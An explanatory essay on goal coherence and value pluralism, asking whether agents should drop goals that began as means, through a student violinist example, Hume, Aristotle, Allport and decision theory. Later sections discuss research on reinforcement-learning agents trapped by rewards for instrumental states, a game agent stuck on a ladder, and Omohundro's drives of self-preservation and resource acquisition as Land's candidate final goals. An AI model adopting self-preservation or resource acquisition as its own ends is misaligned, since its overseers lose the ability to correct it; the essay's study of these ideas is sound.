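# Whether rational agents should drop non-instrumental goals: goal coherence and value pluralism

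## Final goals, instrumental goals and what coherence means

An agent is anything that acts on goals, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers and decision theorists divide an agent's goals into ends, which it wants for their own sake, and means, which it wants because they help bring about something else. On a common view, a rational agent should choose whatever means serve its ends best, and drop a means once it stops serving them. Goals that began as means and became ends are a problem for this view. Some writers regard such goals as mistakes that a clear-headed agent would correct. Others think they are useful, or as legitimate as any other goal, and some doubt that a rational agent has to compare all its goals on a single scale.

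A student starts the violin at fifteen because she wants a university place and has heard that admissions officers like musicians. She comes to love playing. After she gets the place, she still practises ten hours a week. Should she stop, now that playing has served its original purpose?

### Means, ends and goals that are both

A final goal, also called a terminal, intrinsic or ultimate goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. Philosophers describe the value of such things as value "in itself", "as such" or "in its own right", which are among the phrases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps bring about something else.

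One way to tell final goals from instrumental ones is to keep asking why someone wants something. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals, Hume imagined a man who exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no answer. He might also want health so that he can work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concluded that something must be desirable on its own account, since the chain of reasons cannot go on forever. His argument leaves open how many such things there are, because different chains can end in different final goals.

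Another way is to change what the agent believes. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described someone who wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia. If he came to expect that the drug would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. His wish to save her life does not depend on any further belief of that kind. But Yudkowsky noticed that the brother would let her die if saving her would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, and it would be odd to conclude from this that he had only ever wanted her alive as a means. A final goal can be outweighed by other final goals and still be final. So if the student would give up the violin to save her hearing, that does not show that she wants it only for what it brings.

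An agent also has to pursue an instrumental goal without undermining the final goal it serves. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals* (2025), described a baker who dashes out for cocoa. Getting the cocoa is no use if the oven melts or the eggs break in the rush, because the baker wants cocoa only for the cake. The student's violin practice was once instrumental in the same way. At fifteen she had to fit it around her exams, since playing well but failing them would not have got her the place. Now that she wants to play for its own sake, playing competes with her other goals as a final goal.

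Many goals are mixed, meaning the agent wants them partly as means and partly for their own sake. In Book II of Plato's *The Republic*, Socrates agrees that people want knowledge, sight and health both for themselves and for their results, but want exercise and money-making only for their results. He then places justice among the goods people want for both reasons, which he calls the highest class. The student's playing was also a mixed goal during her application year, and it still is if it now helps her concentrate on her degree.

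The psychologist Gordon Allport gave the best-known account of how a means becomes an end in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He described a musician who mastered an instrument because someone had sneered at his playing, and who now loves it more than anything, though the sneers no longer bother him. He also described students who choose a subject because it pleases their parents or meets at a convenient hour, and become absorbed in it for life. Allport called the tie between such a motive and its origin "historical, not functional", because the motive grew out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it. His other examples include a miser who learned thrift when he was poor and still hoards now that he is not, and a businessman who has long been secure but works himself into ill health. Allport's theory explains how such motives develop, but it does not settle whether anyone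 should keep them. Anyone who defends the musician's love of playing on the ground that it is now self-sustaining must say whether that also justifies the miser's hoarding.

### Three readings of the advice

"Drop your non-instrumental goals" could be advice to do any of three quite different things.

The mildest version, pruning, applies only to goals that began as means to something else. The student keeps what she wanted for its own sake before she took up the violin, such as her friendships and an understanding of biology, and gives up playing unless it still serves those goals. Because pruning depends on how a goal arose, it doesn't apply to her roommate if he or she loves the violin just as much but fell for it at a concert, with no thought of admissions.

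A more ambitious version, unifying, reduces many final goals to one. This also affects her friendships, even though they were never a means to anything. Unifying need not require her to give up the violin, since she could make music her only final goal and see her friends only when they help her play.

Taken literally, the advice is to have no final goals (here called "emptying"), since a final goal is by definition non-instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) brings out an obvious difficulty with this in discussing reasons for action. If the only truth about reasons were that a reason for an end passes down to the means, there would be no reasons to act, because there would be no reason for any end to pass down.

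A good argument for dropping some final goals doesn't show that an agent should reduce them to one, and an argument for either change doesn't support dropping them all. People can easily confuse the three because they all sound like ways of tidying up an agent's goals.

### Utility functions, completeness and incomparability

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Most actions could lead to several outcomes, so the agent needs a way to score actions too. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

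EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

The sum runs over every outcome O, and P(O | A) is the probability of O if the agent does A. Yudkowsky applied this to the penicillin example. Suppose "sister lives" has a utility of 1 and "sister dies" has a utility of 0. With penicillin she has a 90% chance of living, and without it 30%. Giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3, so an agent that maximizes expected utility gives the drug.

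The utility function includes only the final goal, the sister's life. Penicillin matters only through the probabilities, because it makes her survival more likely. Similarly, the student's practice at fifteen mattered only because it raised her chance of a place, but now her playing has its own term in the utility function.

An agent with a utility function can want many things, and utility need not be one of them. In Yudkowsky's example, a mother pushes her son out of the path of a truck and dies doing it. She gives a high number to the outcome in which he lives, but the number is only a measure of how much she wants that outcome, not something she wants.

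A utility function can't represent every set of preferences. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Exact indifference is easy to recognize. If the student is indifferent between two identical concert tickets, a one-pound discount on either will make the student prefer that ticket.

Now suppose she is choosing between a career in an orchestra and one in medicine, and prefers neither. If the orchestra raised its salary by a hundred pounds a year, she would prefer the improved job to the original one, but she still would not prefer it to medicine. She is therefore not indifferent between the two careers, because if she were, the raise would make her prefer the orchestra. The careers are incomparable for her, and her preferences are incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because it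 would assign each career a number, and either one number would be larger, implying a preference, or the two would be equal, implying indifference.

### Three senses of coherence

People who tell an agent to make its goals coherent can mean at least three things.

An agent is coherent in the weak sense if it does not defeat its own aims. The standard case of failure is someone who intends an end and believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, but does not intend that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the window is his only way out, but sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. His attitudes do not fit together, even though none of his beliefs is false.

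This kind of incoherence is rarer than one might expect. It arises only when the agent thinks the means is necessary, so someone who intends to go to Alaska but declines to fly is coherent if she plans to go by sea. The agent must also need to intend the means now, and a new doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in her final paperwork. An agent can resolve the incoherence by either taking the means or giving up the end. Other combinations also count as self-defeating, such as intending to do two things that one believes exclude each other. Our violinist is coherent because she intends to play and practises.

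In the strong sense, an agent is coherent if it chooses as if by one utility function. The research group AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, summarized the idea as advice: whatever you care about, give those things consistent numerical values and maximize the expected sum. The phrase "whatever you care about" leaves room for any number of things. One of the examples that AI Impacts (2021) used is a creature that values a red ball at twelve times a blue one. It will take one red ball over ten blue ones and thirteen blue ones over one red. It has two values and is perfectly coherent. Compare a creature whose rate of exchange wobbles. It might sell a red ball for five blue ones in the morning and buy it back for twenty in the afternoon, and end the day fifteen blue balls poorer. (Decision theorists call a series of trades like this a money pump.)

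The same is true of the student. Suppose she has twenty free hours a week and cares about music and her friends, each for its own sake and each with diminishing returns. Let her utility be √v + √f, where v is hours of violin and f is hours with friends. Spending all twenty hours on either one gives √20, about 4.5. Splitting them evenly gives the maximum, √10 + √10, about 6.3. So a perfect maximizer of expected utility could have two final goals and practise ten hours a week. Strong coherence would require her to stop only if her utility function had no term for music, and it does not determine which terms the function includes.

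In the simplifying sense, an agent is more coherent the fewer and simpler its values are. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes something close to this in *Value systematization: how values become coherent (and misaligned)*. He uses "value systematization" to mean a process in which an agent learns to represent its old values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. The student might come to see the violin, mountain walks and good novels as instances of beauty, and come to care about beauty. This unifies the student's values without pruning them, because the violin keeps a place as one of the instances.

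The last two senses are independent of each other. The student with the square roots is coherent in the strong sense with two values, and would still be with two hundred. A miser who cares only about money has very simple values, but if he pays one fee to change his silver into gold and another to change it back, he is incoherent in both the strong and weak senses. The student who cannot rank medicine against the orchestra is not coherent in the strong sense, but whether she must eventually defeat her own aims is disputed.

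### Plural values, plural goals and differing people

The word "pluralism" causes similar confusion. Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one, while value monism is the view that all values reduce to one. Both are views about what is valuable, not descriptions of anyone's psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) also distinguishes value pluralism from relativism, since a pluralist need not think that all value systems are equally true. It separates pluralism, too, from the political question of how far a government may restrict people in living by their values.

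Even monists usually accept that many different things are good. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that many kinds of things share a single property, goodness, in varying degrees. A hedonist thinks pleasure is the only basic value but can still call friendship good because it brings pleasure. Utilitarians can also be pluralists, and some want to maximize well-being but think it consists of several basically different goods.

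How many goals an agent has is a separate question from how many basic values there are. A monist may think that people who aim directly at the one basic value tend to miss it, and so advise them to pursue friendship, music and knowledge without thinking about it. Such a monist would leave the student's goals as they are. A pluralist can also think that someone who cares only about chess is missing a good deal.

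Disagreement between people is different from one person having several final goals. If half the residents of a town live only for music and the other half only for money, the town has diverse values, but each resident has only one final goal. If the student's father thinks she is wasting her time, the conflict is between two people, and a method for settling it may not be a good method for weighing the violin against her friends.

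### The Humean view of ends

On the Humean view, no single goal is irrational in itself. An agent can use reason to discover that it has chosen the wrong means or that its goals conflict with one another, but not to show that any one goal, taken alone, is mistaken.

The label comes from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40. Hume allowed only two ways to call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not bring about the end. He thought no other passion was contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Hume was more radical than the view named after him. He denied that it is contrary to reason to prefer what one admits to be one's own lesser good, and he held that even in the two cases he allowed, strictly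 speaking only the belief is unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many interpreters therefore read him as a sceptic about practical reason altogether.

The modern position closest to the label is a desire-based theory of reasons, on which an agent has reason to do whatever would best satisfy its strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole. On rival value-based theories, reasons depend on what is worth wanting. The two kinds of theory differ on the case of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button to press. Pressing it would be coherent, and on the desire-based theory he also ought to press it, whereas on a value-based theory he presumably ought not to.

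Gentler examples are also uncomfortable for the Humean. In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Adrian Piper discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Even if he is efficient and consistent about it, many people will feel that something has gone wrong with his reason. A Humean has to reply that this feeling is distaste or pity, and that the man has made no error.

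The Humean view gives the violinist no way to argue that music is worth loving, but it also makes her hard to criticize. Hume observed that when we will an action only as a means, we become indifferent to it as soon as we find that it does not produce the effect we wanted. The student knows that practice will not get her a place she already has, yet she still wants to play. By Hume's test, she no longer wants to play merely as a means, and she isn't continuing because of a false belief. A Humean who thinks she should stop will have to show that ten hours a week of violin gets in the way of something else she wants.

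## The case for dropping means that have become ends

The Humean can use decision theory to argue that an agent who comes to want a means for its own sake will sometimes sacrifice what it originally wanted, and will never get more of it in return. This argument does not require her to find anything wrong with loving music.

### Why an ordinary means loses its worth

Yudkowsky's penicillin example is part of an ideal decision system he described in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. The system assigns utility only to outcomes, and expected utility to actions. Yudkowsky compared the two to different types of number in a programming language that doesn't automatically convert between them, so a program that treated an action's expected utility as a utility would stop with an error.

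Instrumental goals do not appear in this simple system because actions lead directly to outcomes. They appear once the agent represents how one event causes another. If an agent wants C, and some state B tends to lead to C however the agent reaches it, the agent can save effort by working out how to get to B, so it values B as a shortcut in planning.

Yudkowsky's everyday example is a trip to buy chocolate. You need the car to reach the supermarket and the keys to open the car, so you pocket the keys. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. You take the keys out of your pocket and order a chocolate pizza. You stop wanting the keys without any persuasion, because you wanted them only while you believed they would get you chocolate.

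Relying on the usual value of a means can mislead an agent, even if that means usually serves its end. Getting into your car is usually a good step towards reaching the supermarket, but not if you rip off the door to get in. An agent that notices this ignores the usual value of getting into the car and calculates the expected utility of the specific action it is about to take.

A means that has become an end is harder to correct. Suppose the brother in the penicillin example has come to value giving the drug for its own sake, at 0.7 on a scale where his sister's survival counts as 1. He then learns that he had the facts backwards, and that the drug would lower her chance of survival from 90% to 30%. If he cared only about her survival, he would withhold it. But he now scores giving the drug at 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 and withholding it at 0.9, so he gives it. He has no false beliefs, and more medical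 evidence won't remove his wish to give the drug, although it would outweigh that wish if it showed that the drug lowered her chance of survival by more than 70 percentage points.

In *Lost Purposes*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky called the idea that instrumental value could become independent of terminal value "not sane by decision-theoretical criteria of sanity".

### What an added goal costs

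The general argument is short. Let U be the agent's original utility function, G a measure of how much it gets of the former means, and w a positive number for how much it now cares about G. Compare two agents with the same options and the same beliefs. One maximizes the expected value of U and chooses action a. The other maximizes the expected value of U + wG and chooses action b. Since a has the highest expected U of all the options, b cannot have more:

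E[U | a] ≥ E[U | b]

Measured by U, the second agent can do no better than the first. It does equally well whenever caring about G doesn't change what it does, or only changes its choice between options that are equally good by U, and it does worse in all other cases.

Take a choice between two plans, with w = 0.5:

| Plan | U | G | U + 0.5G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 10.5 |

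The agent that cares only about U picks plan A. The agent with the added goal picks plan B and loses 2 units of U.

The agent's possible loss of U is also limited. Since b scores at least as well as a on U + wG, the loss is at most w times the extra G gained by choosing b. Here the limit is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If w were below 0.4, the agent would still pick plan A and lose nothing.

When an agent can divide its time finely, even a slight attachment to a new activity sets back its original goal. Suppose that before she took up the violin, the student wanted only to spend time with friends in her twenty free hours a week, so that U = √f, where f is hours with friends. She would spend all twenty hours with them, for a U of about 4.47. If she then came to love playing and maximized √f + 0.5√v, where v is hours of practice, she would spend sixteen hours with friends and four practising, and U would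 fall to 4. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, she would practise for only about twelve minutes a week, and U would fall by about 0.02.

But these are all losses of U. An agent that already cares about G will judge plan B to be better, by 10.5 to 10, and from its point of view going back to plan A would be the mistake. So the argument works best as advice in advance. An agent that cares only about U has a reason not to start caring about G. Anyone who wants to tell the student to stop caring about music now has to add that her original goals are still the right measure of what she does, and the inequality gives no reason to think so. (Whether an agent should protect its present goals from change is a further question.)

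### New goals, founders and shareholders

Ngo, who introduced the term "value systematization", thinks that strategies often become goals in their own right, and that these goals can be worth having. Several of his critics have replied with arguments similar to the one above.

One critic argued that existing goals can gain by trading with one another, but that creating a new goal is purely bad for all of them, because it takes some of the agent's time and money and gives the older goals nothing the agent could not have given them anyway. This is true of the older goals taken together, but not always of each one. Suppose U is the sum of what the student gets from her friends and from her degree. Plan A gives her 5 from each. Plan B, in which she joins an orchestra with her friends, gives her 6 from friendship and only 2 from her degree. If her love of music leads her to choose plan B, she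 gets more from friendship than under plan A, but U falls from 10 to 8.

A defender of new goals can compare them to new employees, who are not purely bad for the people already at a company. The critic accepted that an agent might have to create a new goal if it could not get the work done otherwise. But in many small cases an agent can work out what to do directly from the goals it has, and the critic saw no reason why larger plans should be different. It also seems clear that people can pursue a means for a long time without coming to value it for its own sake, as many do in jobs they never grow to love.

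Another critic described a small research charity that grows into an enormous corporation and acquires new goals along the way, such as profit, good publicity, beating its rivals and paying its executives large bonuses. Shouldn't the founders press a button that would prevent this drift with no downside, and ensure that the organization later spent everything it had accumulated on its original purpose? If so, the critic suggested, agents may drift in practice, but they will drift less as they become more rational.

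The founders seem to have no reason to refuse. But unlike most real safeguards against drift, the button has no drawbacks, and it protects the founders' own goals. The executives would presumably rather not press it.

Yudkowsky, who otherwise sides with the critics, also gives a reason to doubt that minds drift as organizations do. In *Lost Purposes*, he wrote that he rarely notices people losing track of plans they made themselves. Organizations lose track because they have to reward what they can measure today, and because the people who carry out each step need not care about the purpose. One Soviet shoe factory exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. Yudkowsky imagined someone who gets paid for every car door he opens and doesn't care whether the driver reaches the supermarket. This person has not turned a means into an end, since he wants the money. So the problem in a bureaucracy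 is often a conflict between people with different goals, and solving it may not fix anything in the violinist.

A third critic of Ngo's view cited the shareholder-value movement as a case where an organization's original purpose prevailed over goals that had developed around it. In the decades after the Second World War, investors in large American companies mostly deferred to managers, and little compelled managers to maximize profits. By the 1970s, some economists thought that managers were running companies for their own comfort, with corporate jets and needlessly large empires. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed how managers' interests diverge from owners', and reformers later tried to align the two by paying executives in stock. The critic concluded that agents can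 get better at keeping their means in line with their ends, without ever having to turn a means into an end in itself.

This history can also be read much less favorably. An opinion piece in the *Los Angeles Times*, *‘Maximizing shareholder value’ is ill-conceived concept* (2012), complained that public companies had turned from long-term growth to raising their share price in the short term, and that hedge funds had harassed them into selling assets and cutting expenses. If that is right, the reformers made the same mistake they set out to correct. A high share price is useful to owners as a sign that the company is doing well, but a manager with a large block of stock can raise the price in ways that leave the company worse off. The example is therefore better evidence that organizations try to recover their purposes than that they succeed.

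### How large the loss can be

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead to the worst possible result. The loss can therefore be larger than the 2 units out of 10 that may seem tolerable for the sake of a love of music. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers want the reward to track what people want for its own sake. The bad result can occur when the reward also tracks what people want only as a means.

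The example has three states. In the "common state", the agent receives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the "instrumental goal", where it receives a reward of −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which yields an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

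Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. The agent gains 100 and loses 1 each round, so it averages 99/102, or about 0.97, per step.

Suppose that a designer, hoping to encourage progress, replaces the cost at the instrumental goal with a reward of 5. A full round is now worth 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there permanently. By the true measure it earns −1 per step, and no policy does worse. Any reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal would have had the same effect.

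Marklund and colleagues also made the idea of a slight confusion precise. In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state depends on the rewards an agent can expect from there onwards, so a state can have a high value and a low reward. The instrumental goal is like this. With the numbers above, its value is about 97 higher than the common state's, almost as much as the terminal goal's, which is about 99 higher. Write r for the true reward and V for the value. Leaving aside changes of scale, the agent's mistaken reward is a mixture of the two:

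(1 − β)r + βV

β is the degree of confusion, from just above 0 up to 1. In the worked example, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to trap the agent. The theorem is that for any fixed β, however small, the agent ends up trapped if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A slight attachment does far more harm here than it did to the violinist, who lost only twelve minutes a week to it. Her returns from practice diminish, so after a little practice she would rather see her friends, whereas the agent gets the same bonus at every step it spends at the instrumental goal. That bonus, about 2 per step, is also large compared with the true reward the agent can earn, which averages at most 0.97 per step because the agent can collect the reward of 100 only once in about 102 steps.

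Marklund and colleagues expect the same trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to its most rewarding states but can easily stay in states that lead to them. Allport's miser is in this position. His money benefits him only when he spends it, and then he must save again. If he enjoys owning it even a little, he can have that enjoyment every day by never spending it.

This mistake can also arise when a reward function is learned from people's choices. One common method is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer, on the assumption that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a chess player who protects her queen only because it helps her win. A program that watched her choices and ignored her plans could conclude that she values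 the queen for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single moves by how good a position each leaves the agent in, then with unlimited data the program will learn value instead of reward, apart from a constant. In their three-state example, this traps the agent even when M is barely above 1, provided that ε is small.

Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward function. The program needed to use a ladder to get the key that would let it finish the level, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

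The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of confusion is probably too strict to fit real systems. Some rewards for a means are also harmless. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how designers can add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. Roughly, the agent gets a bonus for reaching a promising state and loses it on leaving, so it gains nothing by waiting there. Marklund and colleagues' result also concerns a program that fails to do what other people want. It applies to the violinist only if her goals at fifteen have the same authority over her present self that the designers' goals have over the program.

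### Value traps

The way people get stuck on a means can also be described without mathematics. In a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, software entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg described "value traps". Someone in a value trap pursues something because it is, or once was, associated with what she values for its own sake, but in the long run it doesn't give her what she values. His example is a young person who values autonomy, associates a lack of money with a lack of autonomy, and goes into finance. After thirty years of very hard work, she realizes that she has given up her autonomy for her career.

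Most people, including her, would agree that she should have left sooner. Her case shows why it is useful to check one's means from time to time. Greenberg suggests doing this by imagining the thing without any of its effects. If hyperinflation made money worthless, most people would no longer want it. Similarly, someone with an elaborate plan to become a tenured professor may find that she really wants to understand the world, and that she could do much of that in her spare time.

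But the financier is an easier case than the violinist because, as Greenberg tells it, she carried on through inertia and never came to love finance for its own sake. By applying Greenberg's test, or Hume's, the violinist would find that she wants to play for its own sake, so she would have no trap to escape.

### What the argument assumes

The inequality is certainly true, but it supports dropping G only under three assumptions.

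The argument assumes that U is fixed and contains everything the agent wants for its own sake. If the agent in the table really cares about U + 0.5G and has left G out by mistake, it will choose plan A and score 10 when it could have had 10.5. This mistake is easy to make. Yudkowsky himself says in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people do not know what their own values are or where they came from, and can find out only by error-prone detective work. Someone whose job rewards lying might decide that honesty was only ever a means and start deceiving people for the greater good. If he had valued honesty for its own sake since childhood, he would have thrown away an end because he mistook it for a means. The argument also assumes that the agent has a utility function, and the student who could not rank medicine against the orchestra does not have one.

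The argument also assumes that the agent maximizing U always finds the best plan, however many there are. Yudkowsky admits that his system is not an efficient way to make decisions, since the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. He compares them to all the sentences one could type in a hundred letters, of which there are more than 10¹⁴¹ with a 26-letter alphabet. An agent that cannot search through so many plans might do better by U if it liked, for their own sake, some things that usually lead to good results. The inequality does not rule this out, because it compares two agents that both choose perfectly.

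Finally, the proof assumes that wanting something affects results only through the choices it changes, so both agents face the same plans with the same results. But a student who loves the violin may learn more from an hour's practice than one who practices only to impress admissions officers, and the officers may be able to hear the difference. The student who loves the violin could then have a plan worth 11 units of U that the purely strategic student lacks.

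Even if all three assumptions hold, the argument gives an agent no reason to drop one of several final goals, since U can have a term for each. Greenberg thinks that most people have several. He once believed that everything he valued for the world at large came down to the happiness and suffering of conscious beings, but later decided that he had been wrong about himself, because he also cared about other things, such as people believing what is true. The student's critic can treat her music as G in the formula only if he shows that it does not belong in U. The only difference he can point to between her music and her friendships is that she first took up the violin to get into university, and the formula does not take into account how a goal began.

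## Whether an agent could do without final goals

The violinist's critic has so far asked her to give up music for the sake of her other goals. Taken literally, the advice to drop every non-instrumental goal would require her to give those up too, since she wants her friendships and an understanding of biology for their own sake, and she would have no goals left for her remaining means to serve.

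### Aristotle's regress

Aristotle gave the classic objection to a life without final goals in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that if we wanted each thing only as a way to get another, our reasons would never end and our desire would be "empty and vain". Hume uses the same reasoning when he questions the man who exercises.

Aristotle makes this argument in a sentence that also mentions a chief good, for the sake of which we want everything else. Elizabeth Anscombe, Peter Geach and other philosophers have accused him of a fallacy, because even if every chain of goals ends somewhere, the chains need not all end in the same place. The translator Reeve compares a similar step in the previous chapter to inferring, from each boy's loving a girl, that all the boys love the same girl.

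Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, defended Aristotle against this charge by reading the sentence as two separate premises. The first is that there is some end because of which we pursue all the others. The second is that there is some end we do not pursue because of anything else. Neither implies the other, but together they imply a single chief good. If *a* is the end in the first premise, we pursue every other end because of *a*, so only *a* can be the end in the second. The regress supports only the second premise. So even if it works, it shows that the student needs at least one final goal, but it doesn't support her having only one.

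Vranas thinks the argument does not quite work, because a chain of goals can loop back on itself instead of stopping or going on forever. The student might take lessons in order to give concerts, give concerts in order to earn money, and earn money in order to pay for lessons. She would then want each of her three goals for the sake of another.

Richard Kraut tried to rule out such circles on Aristotle's behalf. He argued that if we want one thing for the sake of a second, the second must be more desirable than the first. In the student's circle, lessons would then have to be more desirable than themselves. Vranas replied that Aristotle also thinks we choose some things, such as honour and pleasure, for their own sake, and that under Kraut's rule these too would have to be more desirable than themselves. If the rule requires only that the second thing be at least as desirable as the first,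 it no longer excludes circles.

Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe gave a better answer. Someone whose desires form a circle could get everything she desires and still gain nothing she really wants, because she wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas objected that she might also want one of the things in the circle for itself. This is a fair objection to Aristotle, who needed an end that we pursue for nothing further, but it doesn't show that an agent could do without final goals, because the thing she wants for itself would be one.

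A little arithmetic supports Broadie and Rowe. Suppose each of the student's three steps has a 90% chance of leading to the next, and each is worth only what it leads to. If V is the value of her lessons, then

V = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × V = 0.729V

and the only number that satisfies this is zero. If every step were certain to succeed, the equation would be V = V. Any number satisfies that, including negative ones, so the circle would still not tell her whether to take lessons or avoid them.

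An agent with no final goals would give every outcome the same utility, so all its actions would have the same expected utility. This agent would still be coherent, because it would maximize expected utility whatever it did and would have no aims to defeat. Coherence alone therefore gives no one a reason to acquire a final goal, and it doesn't explain what is wrong with lacking one.

### Which agents survive

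The student might still go round her circle for years out of habit. Many things sustain themselves without having a purpose, and some writers have argued that competition will leave only agents whose activities all help them persist.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which some agents spend part of their resources on pursuits such as music, humour and friendship, while others put everything into work and reproduction. He suggested that many human pastimes may have helped people survive and reproduce in the past, for instance by impressing possible mates and allies. These pastimes may not always bring such benefits. Suppose two groups start equally rich. One reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, and the other spends a tenth of its surplus on music and grows by 2.7%. After a thousand years, the musical group owns about 5% of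 their combined wealth.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the survivors do nothing but work, and enjoy none of it. In another, minds running on computers hand over more and more of their functions to specialized programs, until the economy is thriving and nobody in it is conscious. Only the second comes close to a world without final goals, since the workers in the first might well value multiplying for its own sake. Bostrom regarded both as catastrophes and argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent them.

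Yudkowsky, in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* (2017), gave a reason to think that final goals are less of a handicap than this suggests. He compared a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips with one whose final goal is to hoard resources. To make paperclips, the first machine also has to acquire matter, which means exploring space, which means building probes, and so on down to laying rails for a cart of titanium. Nearly all its thinking goes into problems like how to build a probe, which the hoarder has to solve too. Even if checking its plans against a more complicated final goal took 5% more computation, an agent could still be very capable.

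Over a long enough competition, though, even a small disadvantage adds up, as it did for the musical group. It matters more when an agent needs to spend its resources. The paperclip machine can reinvest everything for a thousand years, growing almost as fast as the hoarder, and make all its paperclips at the end, whereas the violinist wants to play this week. So competition is hardest on agents whose goals can't be postponed, and an agent whose final goal can be postponed may do nearly as well as one that only wants to grow.

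A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, makes a stronger claim against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. The essay grants that such agents are possible, but argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals involve intelligence and keeping options open have a systematic advantage. A defender can point out that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has to work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes, whereas an agent that wants to become more capable has less to reinterpret. This is a real disadvantage for the paperclip machine, but nobody has measured it, and a machine that had already beaten its rivals could presumably keep its goal anyway.

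### Nick Land's claim

The essay builds on the work of the English philosopher Nick Land, who made a bolder claim in the blog post *Against Orthogonality*. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described several drives that would help an agent achieve almost any goal, including self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Land claimed that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage that Pollack reproduced in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). In support, he asserted that nature has only ever produced final values by letting instrumental ones overgrow.

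If that history is right, it counts against him, because it means that nature has produced final values. Allport's musician, who learned to play because of a sneer and came to love playing, has one. Pollack found the history plausible but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that if there are no purposes beyond nature, he can choose whatever goals he likes, and one of them might be to love his neighbour.

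Land's list of drives also runs into Aristotle's problem. Staying alive helps an agent acquire resources, and resources help it stay alive, which is another circle. Land escaped it by holding that intelligence must be "a value for itself", as Jessica Taylor quotes him in *Book Review: Xenosystems* (2024), her review of his collected posts. So he wanted to replace all other final goals with this one, not to do away with final goals altogether.

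Taylor thinks Land's best argument for this is in his essay *Will-to-Think*. He imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land thought refusing would be self-defeating, because Gandhi would have to trust something else over intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. Taylor would take the pill, though she doesn't think the argument rules out a machine that goes on wanting paperclips. One reader of her review objected that Gandhi has other options, such as looking for a safer way to become more intelligent. Trusting intelligence as a guide is also different from wanting it for its own sake. A traveller may trust her map more than her own sense of direction, but want it only to reach her destination.

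Land thought that the practical question was which side would win. From the answer we might learn what sort of agents there will be, but none of them would learn what to want. People who want large families may come to outnumber people like a celibate monk, but he has made no mistake unless he wanted descendants. If students who don't play an instrument end up with better jobs, the violinist has a reason to practise less only insofar as she wants a better job. She may also have a reason to be careful with money, because if she went bankrupt she might have to sell the violin. Bostrom relied on the same distinction between surviving and being worth wanting when he called the disappearance of music and friendship a catastrophe.

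### Instrumental goals all the way up

Wentworth and Lorell, who were interested in making AI safe, were more hopeful about agents with only instrumental goals. In their example, a baker's errand to get cocoa for a cake comes with limits that nobody has to spell out, such as keeping the oven intact. But if the cake is the baker's only final goal, those limits no longer apply once it is done.

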